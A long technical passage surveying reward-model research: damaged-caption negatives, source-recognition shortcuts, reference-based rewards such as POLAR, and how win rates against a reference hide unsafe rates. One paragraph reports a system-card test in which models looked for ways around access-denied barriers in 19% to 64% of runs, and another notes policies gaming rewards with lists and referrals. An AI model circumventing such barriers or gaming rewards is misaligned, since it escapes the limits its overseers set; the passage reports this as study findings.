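To test random negatives on real data, Li and colleagues trained the whole 2B model with captions of other images as the only rejected outputs. The model learned to reject these captions with 99% accuracy. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 55.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%, while a model trained on damaged captions of the same image scored 58.2%. These differences are small, and some of the advantage of damaged captions over random ones may come from a single category in which the length of the response largely determines the verdict. In that category, the model trained on random captions scored 22.4% and the one trained on damaged captions scored 45.1%.

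A parallel experiment with generated images gave a similar result. The rejected image came either from a different prompt or from the same prompt with one detail changed. Heads trained with images from different prompts agreed with a benchmark's labels 52.7% of the time, less than the 53.2% they would have scored by always giving the more common label. Heads trained with one-detail changes reached 56.0%. None of these gaps is conclusive alone, but they are all in the same direction as in the toy case. The results also show that accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to accuracy on the benchmark. When Li and colleagues replaced about 14 words per caption instead of one, training-task accuracy rose from 82.0% to 99.6%, but benchmark accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

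Another head learned from pairs of captions for the same image, in which a person had written the chosen caption and the 2B model had written the rejected one. The Smart Reply discriminator had the same task, but without images. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, far below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing every verdict would have given 64%, so the head had learned something. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise human authorship. Models wrote both responses in each benchmark pair, and the response that the head rated as more human was usually the one labelled worse. When the head picked the best of 16 captions, 42% of its picks mentioned an object not in the image, compared with 39% of random picks.

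Such pairs differ in author, length and style as well as in accuracy, and the formula allows any of these differences to affect the score. Length can affect it even when both sources have the same average length. Suppose half the captions in each source are long, but the good source mostly has long captions for crowded scenes and short ones for simple scenes, while the sampler does the opposite. Length then changes the density ratio for every image.

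Length influenced the heads even though two thirds of the damaged captions they were trained on had as many words as the originals. On the length-sensitive category, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. In repeated short training runs with the same sampler, scores correlated with length at −0.57 for the 2B model and +0.44 for the 8B model. Most comparisons in a batch involve captions of two different images, and those captions differ in length whatever the program does to them.

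### Two heads with the same benchmark score

The method does well on benchmarks for the resources it uses. The 32B head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a second set of labelled pairs, where OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had scored 65.8%. The two scored about the same on two other benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tried the same 32B model as a prompted judge on one benchmark, where it scored 64.6%, compared with 59.9% for the head.

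The study then shows how much a benchmark score can leave out. For a linear head with an ordinary penalty λ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

w = (β / λ) · E[σ(−β w · d) d], where d = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

and β is the factor of 0.1. The expression in brackets is the difference between the two captions' lists of numbers, multiplied by the probability that the head still gives to the wrong verdict. The head therefore points along the average difference between the chosen and rejected captions, with the hardest pairs counting most. Two samplers that damage captions in different ways should produce heads that point in different directions. The optimiser in the experiments does not solve exactly this equation, so the prediction needed a test.

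Li and colleagues sorted the damaged captions by how far the damage had lowered their rating from CLIP, an older OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits an image. They trained one 2B head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the large-drop head scored 59.7% and the small-drop head 60.3%. On the pairs in VL-RewardBench that test for hallucination, meaning claims that the image does not support, the large-drop head scored 72.0% and the small-drop head 78.4%. The large-drop head did better on the reasoning pairs, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

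The hallucination gap of 6.4 points, or 48 of 749 pairs, is unlikely to be luck, but the reasoning gap is 21 of 317 pairs and could be. In a repeat on the 4B model, the head trained on damage that CLIP could detect led by 4.4 points on hallucination. The difference between the two kinds of damage is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of pairs the damage comes after the part CLIP reads. The quarter with the smallest drops comes from those pairs. The heads may have learned about different positions in a caption as much as different kinds of mistake.

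### Training on the model's own mistakes

A program that swaps colour words makes different mistakes from a captioning model. The heads trained on damaged captions could detect a planted error but could not identify the most truthful of 16 genuine captions. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the planted errors with the model's own mistakes. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, used automatic checks to sort them into right and wrong, and paired a right response with a wrong one from the same prompt. About 70% of the 3,462 pairs came from questions with known answers.

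The rest came from captions, which were checked with CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects known to be absent from the image. A captioning model that always took the most likely next word mentioned an absent object in 37.1% of its captions. Having the new head pick one of 16 captions lowered this to 32.0%, a reduction of 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). The 8B damaged-caption head had raised it to 39.7%. A perfect choice among the 16 would have lowered it to 7.7%, so the new head achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement.

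The new head was worse at judging other models' responses. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the damaged-caption head it replaced. The two scored about the same on the reasoning part of another benchmark, at 53.9% and 53.3%. The loss may be avoidable. A 4B head trained first on damaged captions and then on verified mistakes scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point more than with damaged captions alone.

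CHAIR both labelled the caption pairs and measured the reduction in hallucination, a weakness that Li and colleagues acknowledge. A head that had learned to prefer captions naming fewer of the objects on CHAIR's list would also have done well, even if its captions were less informative or wrong in other ways. Hallucination still fell by 4.1 points when the head was trained without one of the two caption sets and tested on it. That rules out memorised images as the explanation, but the measure was still CHAIR. A version for generated images has the same problem, because one object detector both labelled the training images and decided which of the selected images passed.

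One test scored answers to 500 hard questions about images against known correct answers. The 8B model was often confidently wrong, and the most common of its 16 answers to each question was right 66.8% of the time. Using the 2B damaged-caption head to choose among the 16 raised accuracy to 77.6%. Choosing the answer to which the untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability gave 76.0%, and the 1.6-point difference is within the margin of error.

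A control with pairs in random order also weakened the case for using the heads to train a captioning model. Li and colleagues trained the 2B model directly on pairs of its own outputs. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a damaged-caption head chose the pairs, to 41.4% when the automatic checks did, and to 41.2% with random order.

### Continuations of web pages

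Several of the same researchers had already tried the idea on text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split web pages about mathematics into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The true continuation was the chosen output, and the continuations of the other openings in the batch were the rejected ones. If the rejected continuations came from unrelated pages, the best score would be the logarithm of how much more probable a continuation is after the given opening than in general. This score measures association, like the score for random negatives in the toy case.

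The results improved when the rejected continuations were harder to dismiss. Training on 11 million tokens of text raised a 3B model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by up to 7.7 points, and by 16.1 points on mathematics. When the program cut pages only at the ends of sentences, the gain was 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues explain that this rule discarded many passages and left batches of unrelated text, whereas cutting anywhere kept neighbouring pieces of the same page in one batch. The rule also changed which text the model learned from, which may account for part of the difference. The gain also rose with batch size, from 1.0 point for batches of 8 to 7.7 for batches of 32.

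Every comparison here is between continuations of the same opening, so the comparisons again leave f(x) undetermined. Fan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps all scores near zero. Without it, picking the highest-scoring of many answers to school maths problems eventually became less accurate than picking at random, perhaps because a few outputs had extreme scores.

They also used the scores to train two language models on mathematics. As a control, they included a reward model with the same starting network but no training. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of maths problems.

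| Source of the reward | 3B model, MATH | 3B model, GSM8K | 8B model, MATH | 8B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Reward model trained on web pages | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| 3B reward model trained on curated preferences | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

The reward model trained on web pages beat the untrained one in every column. But on MATH the 3B model gained 13.1 points with the untrained reward model and 15.2 with the trained one, so only about two points are attributable to the web pages. Without the untrained model as a control, the whole 15.2-point gain would have looked like evidence that the reward model could detect good mathematics.

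The web pages may be more useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. When Fan and colleagues trained 3B models on that data, a model that had first learned from web pages gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for one that had not. An instruction-tuned version of the same model gained 13.1 points without any web pages.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

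Developers also make pairs without annotators by taking the chosen output from a model they believe is stronger and the rejected output from a weaker one. An early example, *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt would respond better. GPT-4's verdicts broadly supported this, since win rates against a fixed 7B model rose with size. But a 7B model with a carefully written prompt did better than a 30B model with an ordinary one, so labels based on size alone would sometimes have been backwards.

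The chosen output need not be good. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on the difference in quality between two outputs can make a model better than either of them. One experiment used the number of bold sections as a stand-in for quality. Training on pairs in which the chosen response had more bold sections made the model write more of them, even when neither response had many. This supports the hypothesis but also illustrates the danger, since the training would have worked the same way for any other feature that differed between the two responses, whether or not it reflected quality.

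When all the responses on each side of the pairs come from one fixed model, many features distinguish the two sides. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families and found that length was an easy shortcut. A simple classifier could also separate the two sources by style. Whether a response followed a requested format helped identify its source, because the models did so inconsistently. The study links these shortcuts to unstable training and worse results, and suggests drawing outputs from a wider range of models to weaken them.

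Human labels do not remove the problem, because people also tend to prefer some models' outputs. *IsoVRBench* (2026) measured this on existing benchmarks for judges of generated video. On one of them, the video generator Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. Knowing only which two generators made the videos was enough to predict 74.1% to 78.2% of the human verdicts, depending on the benchmark. The reward model VideoReward, which examines the videos, predicted fewer verdicts correctly.

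A judge that favours the stronger system is often correct, so accuracy on such a benchmark can't show whether it assessed the output or recognised the source. The informative pairs are those in which the usually weaker system won. *Style over Substance* (2026) tested trained judges on such pairs from a dataset of written descriptions of people's emotions, where a simple word-based classifier could identify which of seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time. The judges sided with the usually preferred system on 63–80% of these pairs, and their scores fell to between 20 and 42, where guessing gives about 50. These results are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than high accuracy on ordinary pairs could be.

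The effect appears to be smaller in general-purpose reward models, whose training data mix many sources. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores for 4,800 responses with how typical each response was of particular language models. Typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual language models.

The sampler can also affect scores when no source has a recognisable style, because real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't fit, the best Bradley-Terry score depends on how often each output appears in the comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. If all three outputs are equally common, they get equal scores. If C is very rare, the same preferences put A ahead of B by about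 ln 2, or 0.69.

Developers can make pairs of programs that differ in little except correctness, much as Li and colleagues did with captions. The training data in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) include pairs of a working program and a copy with a planted bug. Their makers removed comments that might reveal the bug. A large language model then judged every pair, and the researchers discarded those on which it disagreed with the label. This removes some labelling errors, but it also removes pairs whose bugs the larger model missed, so the reward model never trains on them.

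## Rewards measured from a reference answer

The reward models trained on damaged captions and web pages used a reference only during training. Developers can also use one when scoring, by comparing each output with a typical or desired answer to the same prompt. One way is to subtract the reference answer's reward, so that the score measures how much higher the output's reward is. Another is to give the reward model both answers and reward closeness, as a system called POLAR does. The difference matters most when an output is better than the reference, because subtraction gives it more reward than a copy of the reference would get, while rewarding closeness normally gives it less.

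### Where early reward models put zero

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 with a reward model that had learned from people's choices among four continuations of a text. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model. This kept scores comparable across versions of the reward model, which they retrained 19 times in some runs.

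The next year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward model's scores for summaries of Reddit posts so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues later did the same with their labelers' answers for InstructGPT. In both cases, a score of 0 meant a typical human answer rather than a typical output of the starting model, as it had in 2019.

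A typical human answer was fairly easy to beat. Labelers preferred a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time after correcting for length, which had accounted for about five points of its lead. For news articles, labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the dataset's reference summary.

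Moving the zero does not change what training aims for. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. (The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) With u for the reward, π₀ for the starting policy and γ for the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

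π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y) / γ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding 5 to every reward for a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so π* stays the same.

Training uses a limited number of outputs to estimate how to adjust the policy. Centering the rewards by subtracting a baseline can make these estimates less noisy, as *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains, and Rafailov and colleagues give the same reason for doing it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) still uses centering. It subtracts each training batch's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that reward models with different scales can be compared fairly. Unlike subtracting, dividing changes the target, because it has the same effect as changing γ.

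### A reward that levels off above the reference

The choice of reference starts to matter once the centered reward passes through a curve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve from a definition: an output is good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference answer. They want the trained policy to behave like the starting policy, but with more weight on outputs that are likely to be good:

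π_target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, this is the starting policy restricted to good outputs. The formula matches the one for π* if the reward is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Putting in the Bradley-Terry probability of beating the reference gives Theorem 1:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reward of the reference answer to prompt x is r_ref(x). Any quantity f(x) that training left undetermined appears in both this reward and the reward of the answer being scored, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

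The slope of this curve equals the probability of losing to the reference. The slope is 0.95 for an output that trails the reference by 3, so an improvement there counts almost as much as it would with the raw reward, but only 0.05 for an output that leads by 3. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that does so 99.9% of the time. With γ at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller shift seems safer, since a learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such answers.

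With a single reward, the transformation never changes which of two answers to the same prompt ranks higher. It changes how much improving one answer rather than another adds to the training objective. With several rewards, it can also change the ranking.

Suppose one answer scores 3 above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on harmlessness, while another equals the reference on both. Their centered rewards are (3, −3) and (0, 0), and each pair sums to 0. After the transformation, the uneven answer scores −0.05 − 3.05 = −3.10 and the even one scores −0.69 − 0.69 = −1.39. Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, if judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, each sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both. That probability is 4.5% for the uneven answer and 25% for the even one. The two separate rewards are not enough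 to confirm that independence.

Moving the references changes the result, although the answers and the reward models stay the same.

| Change to the references | Uneven answer | Its score | Even answer | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −3) | −3.10 | (0, 0) | −1.39 |
| Both 3 lower | (6, 0) | −0.70 | (3, 3) | −0.10 |
| Both 3 higher | (0, −6) | −6.70 | (−3, −3) | −6.10 |
| Harmlessness reference 4 lower | (3, 1) | −0.36 | (0, 4) | −0.71 |

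The even answer's lead is 1.71 with the original references and shrinks to 0.60 when both references move up or down by 3. Both answers are already good enough if the references are very low, while very high references make the curve nearly straight, so the transformed rewards behave like a plain sum. In the last row, both answers exceed the lowered harmlessness reference, so the more helpful one wins. Wang and colleagues lower one reference to shift the emphasis to the other reward, instead of using weights.

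### Testing the transformation

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's human preference data, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, which put the bend in the reward curve near the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because nearly any real attempt at an answer would beat it and the reward would level off at once. They instead sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards as the helpfulness reference.

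Two other models judged the results. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, and the other was a larger PaLM 2 that compared answers in both orders. According to both judges, the transformed reward did better than the raw reward at every tested distance from the starting policy.

The PaLM 2 verdicts are more convincing because the larger reward model's helpfulness test favoured the transformed reward. That test counted an answer as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, the same bar that the transformed reward had used in training. PaLM 2 instead compared each answer with an ordinary sample from the starting model. Wang and colleagues also counted how often answers used two shortcuts that earn high rewards without improving the answer: formatting it as a list, and telling the user to see a professional such as a doctor or lawyer.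 Policies trained on the raw reward used both heavily as they moved away from the starting model, and the transformation reduced this considerably.

In the experiments with both rewards, the transformed sum also beat the best of nine weighted sums. Part of this advantage came from how the test defined a win. An answer won if it beat the starting model's median on both counts, and when the experiment picked the best of up to 191 samples, the transformed sum used those same medians as its references. The test shows that the method achieves its intended goal, but a different formula might work better for another goal, such as the highest average helpfulness among safe answers.

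Centering and the log-sigmoid curve improved performance only when used together. Centering alone left performance unchanged, as the formula for π* predicts. The curve alone, with 0 as the reference for every prompt, made performance worse. Raw scores have no common zero across prompts, so a fixed reference makes the reward level off too early on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

### POLAR: recognising the source of an answer

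*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents POLAR, a reward model that takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns one number for the candidate. POLAR first learns to recognise whether two outputs come from the same policy, which requires no human labels.

For each training example, a program picks two policies at random. One writes two outputs, a and a′, for the same prompt, and the other writes one output, b. With a as the reference, training minimises

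L_pretrain = −E[log σ(r(x, a, a′) − r(x, a, b))]

The pool contains 184 policies: 53 base language models, 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one further base model, and 53 chat models. Together they produced 3.6 trillion tokens, about 99% of them from base models continuing ordinary text. When sampling stayed too close to the policies' most probable words, their outputs were too similar to tell apart, and when it was too random, the outputs no longer represented the policies well. Pre-training the version with 7 billion parameters (7B) took 912 processors 175 hours.

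By the same reasoning as for the damaged captions, the best score is approximately the logarithm of a density ratio. The ratio is how much more probable the candidate is under the policy that wrote the reference than under the other policies in the pool. It doesn't measure quality, so if a weak model wrote the reference, another answer from that model should score higher than an answer from a stronger one. In the caption experiments, a reward model that had learned to recognise human authorship scored well below chance. Recognising the source is useful in POLAR because the developer can choose the source.

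Human judgment enters in the next stage. People ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer then serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst:

L_rank = −E[log σ(r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst))]

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR's agreement with human preferences on questions with several ranked answers. They gave it the top answer as the reference and checked whether it scored the second-ranked answer above the third. On STEM questions, POLAR-7B did so 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for what they call the best earlier reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%.

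These gaps are somewhat overstated. An appendix shows that one earlier reward model, InternLM2-Reward-20B, reached 60.7% in STEM and 60.5% in creative writing when its prompt included the reference answer. The percentages also imply that the categories are small, with about 84 questions in STEM and 76 in creative writing.

Dou and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and picked whichever answer was closer to the reference. This scored 72.9% in STEM and 78.1% in creative writing, so similarity to the reference accounts for most of POLAR's lead in these two categories. Across all twelve categories, however, the method averaged only 65.5%, compared with 76.3% for POLAR-7B and 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, an earlier reward model that had no reference answer.

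### What pre-training adds

Dou and colleagues also trained reward models without some of these components. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on human preferences and the average score of a policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with that reward model. The policy averaged 56.49 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
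|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings and a reference answer | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Full POLAR, with pre-training | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

A 1.8B version with pre-training but no human rankings reached 66.3% on preferences. At 7B, pre-training made no difference to preference accuracy, and the reference answer accounted for all the gain over an ordinary reward model. After reinforcement learning, however, the reference added 1.0 point to the policy's average and pre-training added another 2.4. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference accuracy does not reliably predict how well a reward model will train a policy. This may be because the preference test contains a few finished answers per question, whereas a policy in training produces many new ones, and pre-training had covered a far wider range of outputs than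 the rankings had.

The reinforcement learning experiments used 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. With POLAR-7B as the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 47.36 to 56.33 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.49 to 70.47. The strongest rival reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, raised them only to 49.64 and 67.15. The reference answers alone do not explain the gains, because direct imitation of the same answers raised Qwen2.5-32B only to 65.82 and slightly lowered the averages of two smaller policies.

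Five of the 20 benchmarks test general chat, with language models as judges, and account for 60% of Llama's gain. On one of them, AlpacaEval, Llama's score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. Some of this gain may come from a change of style, since these judges may favour answers that resemble those of leading models, and leading models wrote the references. But Llama's scores on the other 15 benchmarks, mostly tests with known answers, also rose by 4.8 points on average. Its score rose by 10 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and fell by 10 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

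Later figures for a stronger policy show a similar split. According to InternLM's *POLAR* code page, training Qwen3-8B with POLAR raised its score from 58.4 to 72.1 on the chat benchmark WildBench and from 83.7 to 93.0 on a set of short programming tasks. Its score on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose only from 75.5 to 75.8.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

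Two published examples show how strongly POLAR's scores depend on the reference. Both use the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In the paper by Dou and colleagues, the reference is one short sentence giving the answer. On InternLM's page, it also spells out the word to count the letters. Some answers are also worded slightly differently in the two examples.

| Answer | Score with the short reference | Score with the worked-out reference |
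|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Correct, short | −1.34 | −6.71 |
| Correct, worked out | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Counts three, then answers two | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Wrong, short | −9.52 | −10.82 |

POLAR scored the short correct answer 5.1 higher than the worked-out correct answer when the reference was short, and 4.7 lower when the reference was worked out. As Bradley-Terry probabilities, these gaps are 99% preferences in opposite directions, even though both answers are correct. POLAR scored the correct answers above the wrong ones with both references, but with the worked-out reference, the short correct answer scored only 0.4 higher than an answer that contradicted itself.

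In another example, the task was to write a short, witty summary of the novel *Dune*. A copy of the reference joke scored 0.47, a different joke that also met the request scored −6.92, and a near-copy of the reference with false details about magic and wizards scored −7.71. Dou and colleagues present this as evidence that POLAR does more than measure similarity. The order supports them, since a plain comparison of wording would have ranked the near-copy above the different joke. But the different joke scored 7.4 points below the copy and only 0.8 above the false one. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of such gaps as well as their order, so a policy would gain much more reward from imitating the reference than from being accurate in its own words. However, the developers chose these examples, and two prompts cannot show how common such gaps are.

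### Mediocre references

Under the log-sigmoid reward, answers better than a mediocre reference still earn more, but the reward soon levels off. If the reward is closeness to the reference, an answer that improves on a mediocre one may lose reward. Dou and colleagues did not test mediocre references. Their preference test always used the top-ranked answer as the reference, and their references for reinforcement learning all came from strong models. They acknowledge that POLAR depends on references and that good ones are costly, and they suggest using several per prompt, particularly for open-ended tasks. They also mention early signs that POLAR can identify correct answers using a reference from a different prompt that needs similar reasoning. That would suggest it matches more than wording, but they give no figures.

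The closest later test uses prompted judges instead of POLAR. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open language models judge pairs of answers that people had already compared, with and without a reference answer from GPT-4o. Without the reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 77.7% when they were prompted to pick the answer more similar to the reference, and to 79.1% when they were prompted to use the reference as a guide to accuracy and instruction-following. Matching a strong reference therefore gave 4.0 of the 5.4 points gained.

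The benefit depended on how much better the reference was than what the judge could produce alone. The weakest judge, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.2% to 69.6%. Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse.

Shi and colleagues then varied the quality of the references in training. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the reference answers. Next, they sampled several of its answers to each prompt, chose the best and worst by one of the methods below, and trained it to prefer the best. The table gives its scores on two chat benchmarks after training with references from DeepSeek-V3 and from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

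| How the best and worst answers were chosen | DeepSeek-V3: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no choice | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Shared words with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | – | – |
| Similar meaning to the reference (BERTScore) | 58.8 | 53.0 | – | – |
| Llama as judge, without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
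| Llama as judge, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Rewarding plain similarity to the reference answer helped less than rewarding Llama's judgments made without a reference. This suggests that the similarity method's good results on STEM and creative-writing preferences in the POLAR experiments would not have carried over fully to training. Those experiments did not test this, because they trained no policy on embedding similarity alone.

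The weaker references hurt most during imitation, where the AlpacaEval score was 25 points lower. They still helped when used to guide the judge, adding 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 5.6 and 4.9 for the stronger references. The stronger references therefore helped more on AlpacaEval and the weaker ones more on Arena-Hard, and both benchmarks rely on language models as judges. Still, the results suggest that an answer can be useful to a judge even if it is a poor one to imitate. The gains from references also varied by task. They were large in coding and mathematics and, for a second policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in creative work.

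Even the best of these policies scored well below DeepSeek-V3, which got 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a policy becomes as good as the model that writes its references. The summarizers that Stiennon and colleagues trained surpassed their human references, but those references only set the zero point of the reward, and the summarizers were not rewarded for matching them.

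## Safety scores and the reference behind them

A model can be much safer than its reference and still not be safe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, includes a test of how models react to barriers such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. A pairwise judge comparing the two models would have recorded that Astra was safer, but not that it still looked for a way around the barrier in almost one run in five.

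### The arithmetic of relative safety

Take a judge that considers only safety. If exactly one of two outputs is safe, it picks that one. Otherwise it declares a tie, which counts one half. Let m be the share of the model's outputs that are unsafe, and q the share of the reference's. Compared with a tie, the model gains half a point when only the reference is unsafe and loses half a point when only the model is:

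W = 0.5 + 0.5 × [P(only the reference is unsafe) − P(only the model is unsafe)]

Adding the cases in which both are unsafe to each probability turns them into q and m without changing the difference between them, so

W = 0.5 + 0.5 × (q − m)

The formula holds whether the two fail on the same prompts or on different ones. In the barrier test, it would give Astra a win rate of 72.5% against Sol.

If the reference is unsafe 60% of the time, a model that is unsafe 5% of the time scores 77.5%, and one that is unsafe 1% of the time scores 79.5%. The safer model produces one fifth as many unsafe outputs but scores only two points higher. Going from 45% unsafe to 41% would also add two points. Even a model that was never unsafe could not score above 80%.

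The table shows what happens with other references. In the last column, the judge no longer ties when both outputs are safe or both are unsafe. It picks the model's output in 60% of these cases because it likes the style. (This column assumes that the model and the reference fail independently.)

| Reference's unsafe rate | Model unsafe 1% | Model unsafe 5% | Model unsafe 5%, with favoured style |
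|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 81.6% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 57.4% |

With a judge that declares ties, changing the reference moves both models' scores by the same amount, so the gap stays at two points, whereas it grew and shrank in the Bradley-Terry example with four references. But the judge's preference for one style is enough to put the less safe model ahead in every row. That preference matters more as the reference gets safer, because more comparisons are then between two safe outputs.

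If the reference's unsafe rate q is known, the model's unsafe rate is m = q − (2W − 1), where W is the model's win rate. Without q, a win rate of 77.5% is compatible with any unsafe rate from 0% to 45%. Counting unsafe outputs directly can also take less data. If all outputs are independent, distinguishing an unsafe rate of 5% from one of 1% at 1.96 standard errors takes about 140 labelled outputs per model, compared with about 1,300 comparisons per model against fresh outputs from the reference with a 60% unsafe rate. The comparisons take more data because chance variation in the reference adds noise, which can be removed by comparing both models with the same stored reference outputs.

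### A cost model with a fixed zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a judge that estimates both which of two answers is more harmful and whether an answer is harmful at all. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories and unsafe otherwise. They also ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

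For a pair in which a is the more harmful answer and b the less harmful one, the cost model C minimises

L = −E[log σ(C(x, a) − C(x, b))] − E[log σ(s_a · C(x, a)) + log σ(s_b · C(x, b))]

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The second part is small when unsafe answers have costs well above zero and safe answers have costs well below it.

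Dai and colleagues show that the labels also act as comparisons. They imagine a virtual answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. The Bradley-Terry probability that answer y is more harmful than the virtual answer is σ(C(x, y) − 0), or σ(C(x, y)). An unsafe label means that y was the more harmful of the two, and a safe label means that the virtual answer was. Nobody has to write the virtual answer, because only its cost enters the formula.

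The virtual answer gives the costs a fixed zero point, which ordinary pairs don't, because shifting every cost for a prompt by the same amount now changes the loss. For example, a safe answer with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the label loss, but if its cost rises by 4, to 2, it adds 2.13.

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds and trained new reward and cost models each time. They also trained a pair of models on balanced data from all three rounds. The table gives percent accuracy on test data.

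| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model: which answer is more harmful | 74.5 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Cost model: safe or unsafe | 95.6 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| Reward model: which answer is more helpful | 78.1 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

The rankings were probably harder to learn because people disagreed about them. The crowdworkers' agreement rate was only 66.5% on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness. Safe-or-unsafe accuracy dropped after round 1, when researchers began adding prompts that had got past the model's defences.

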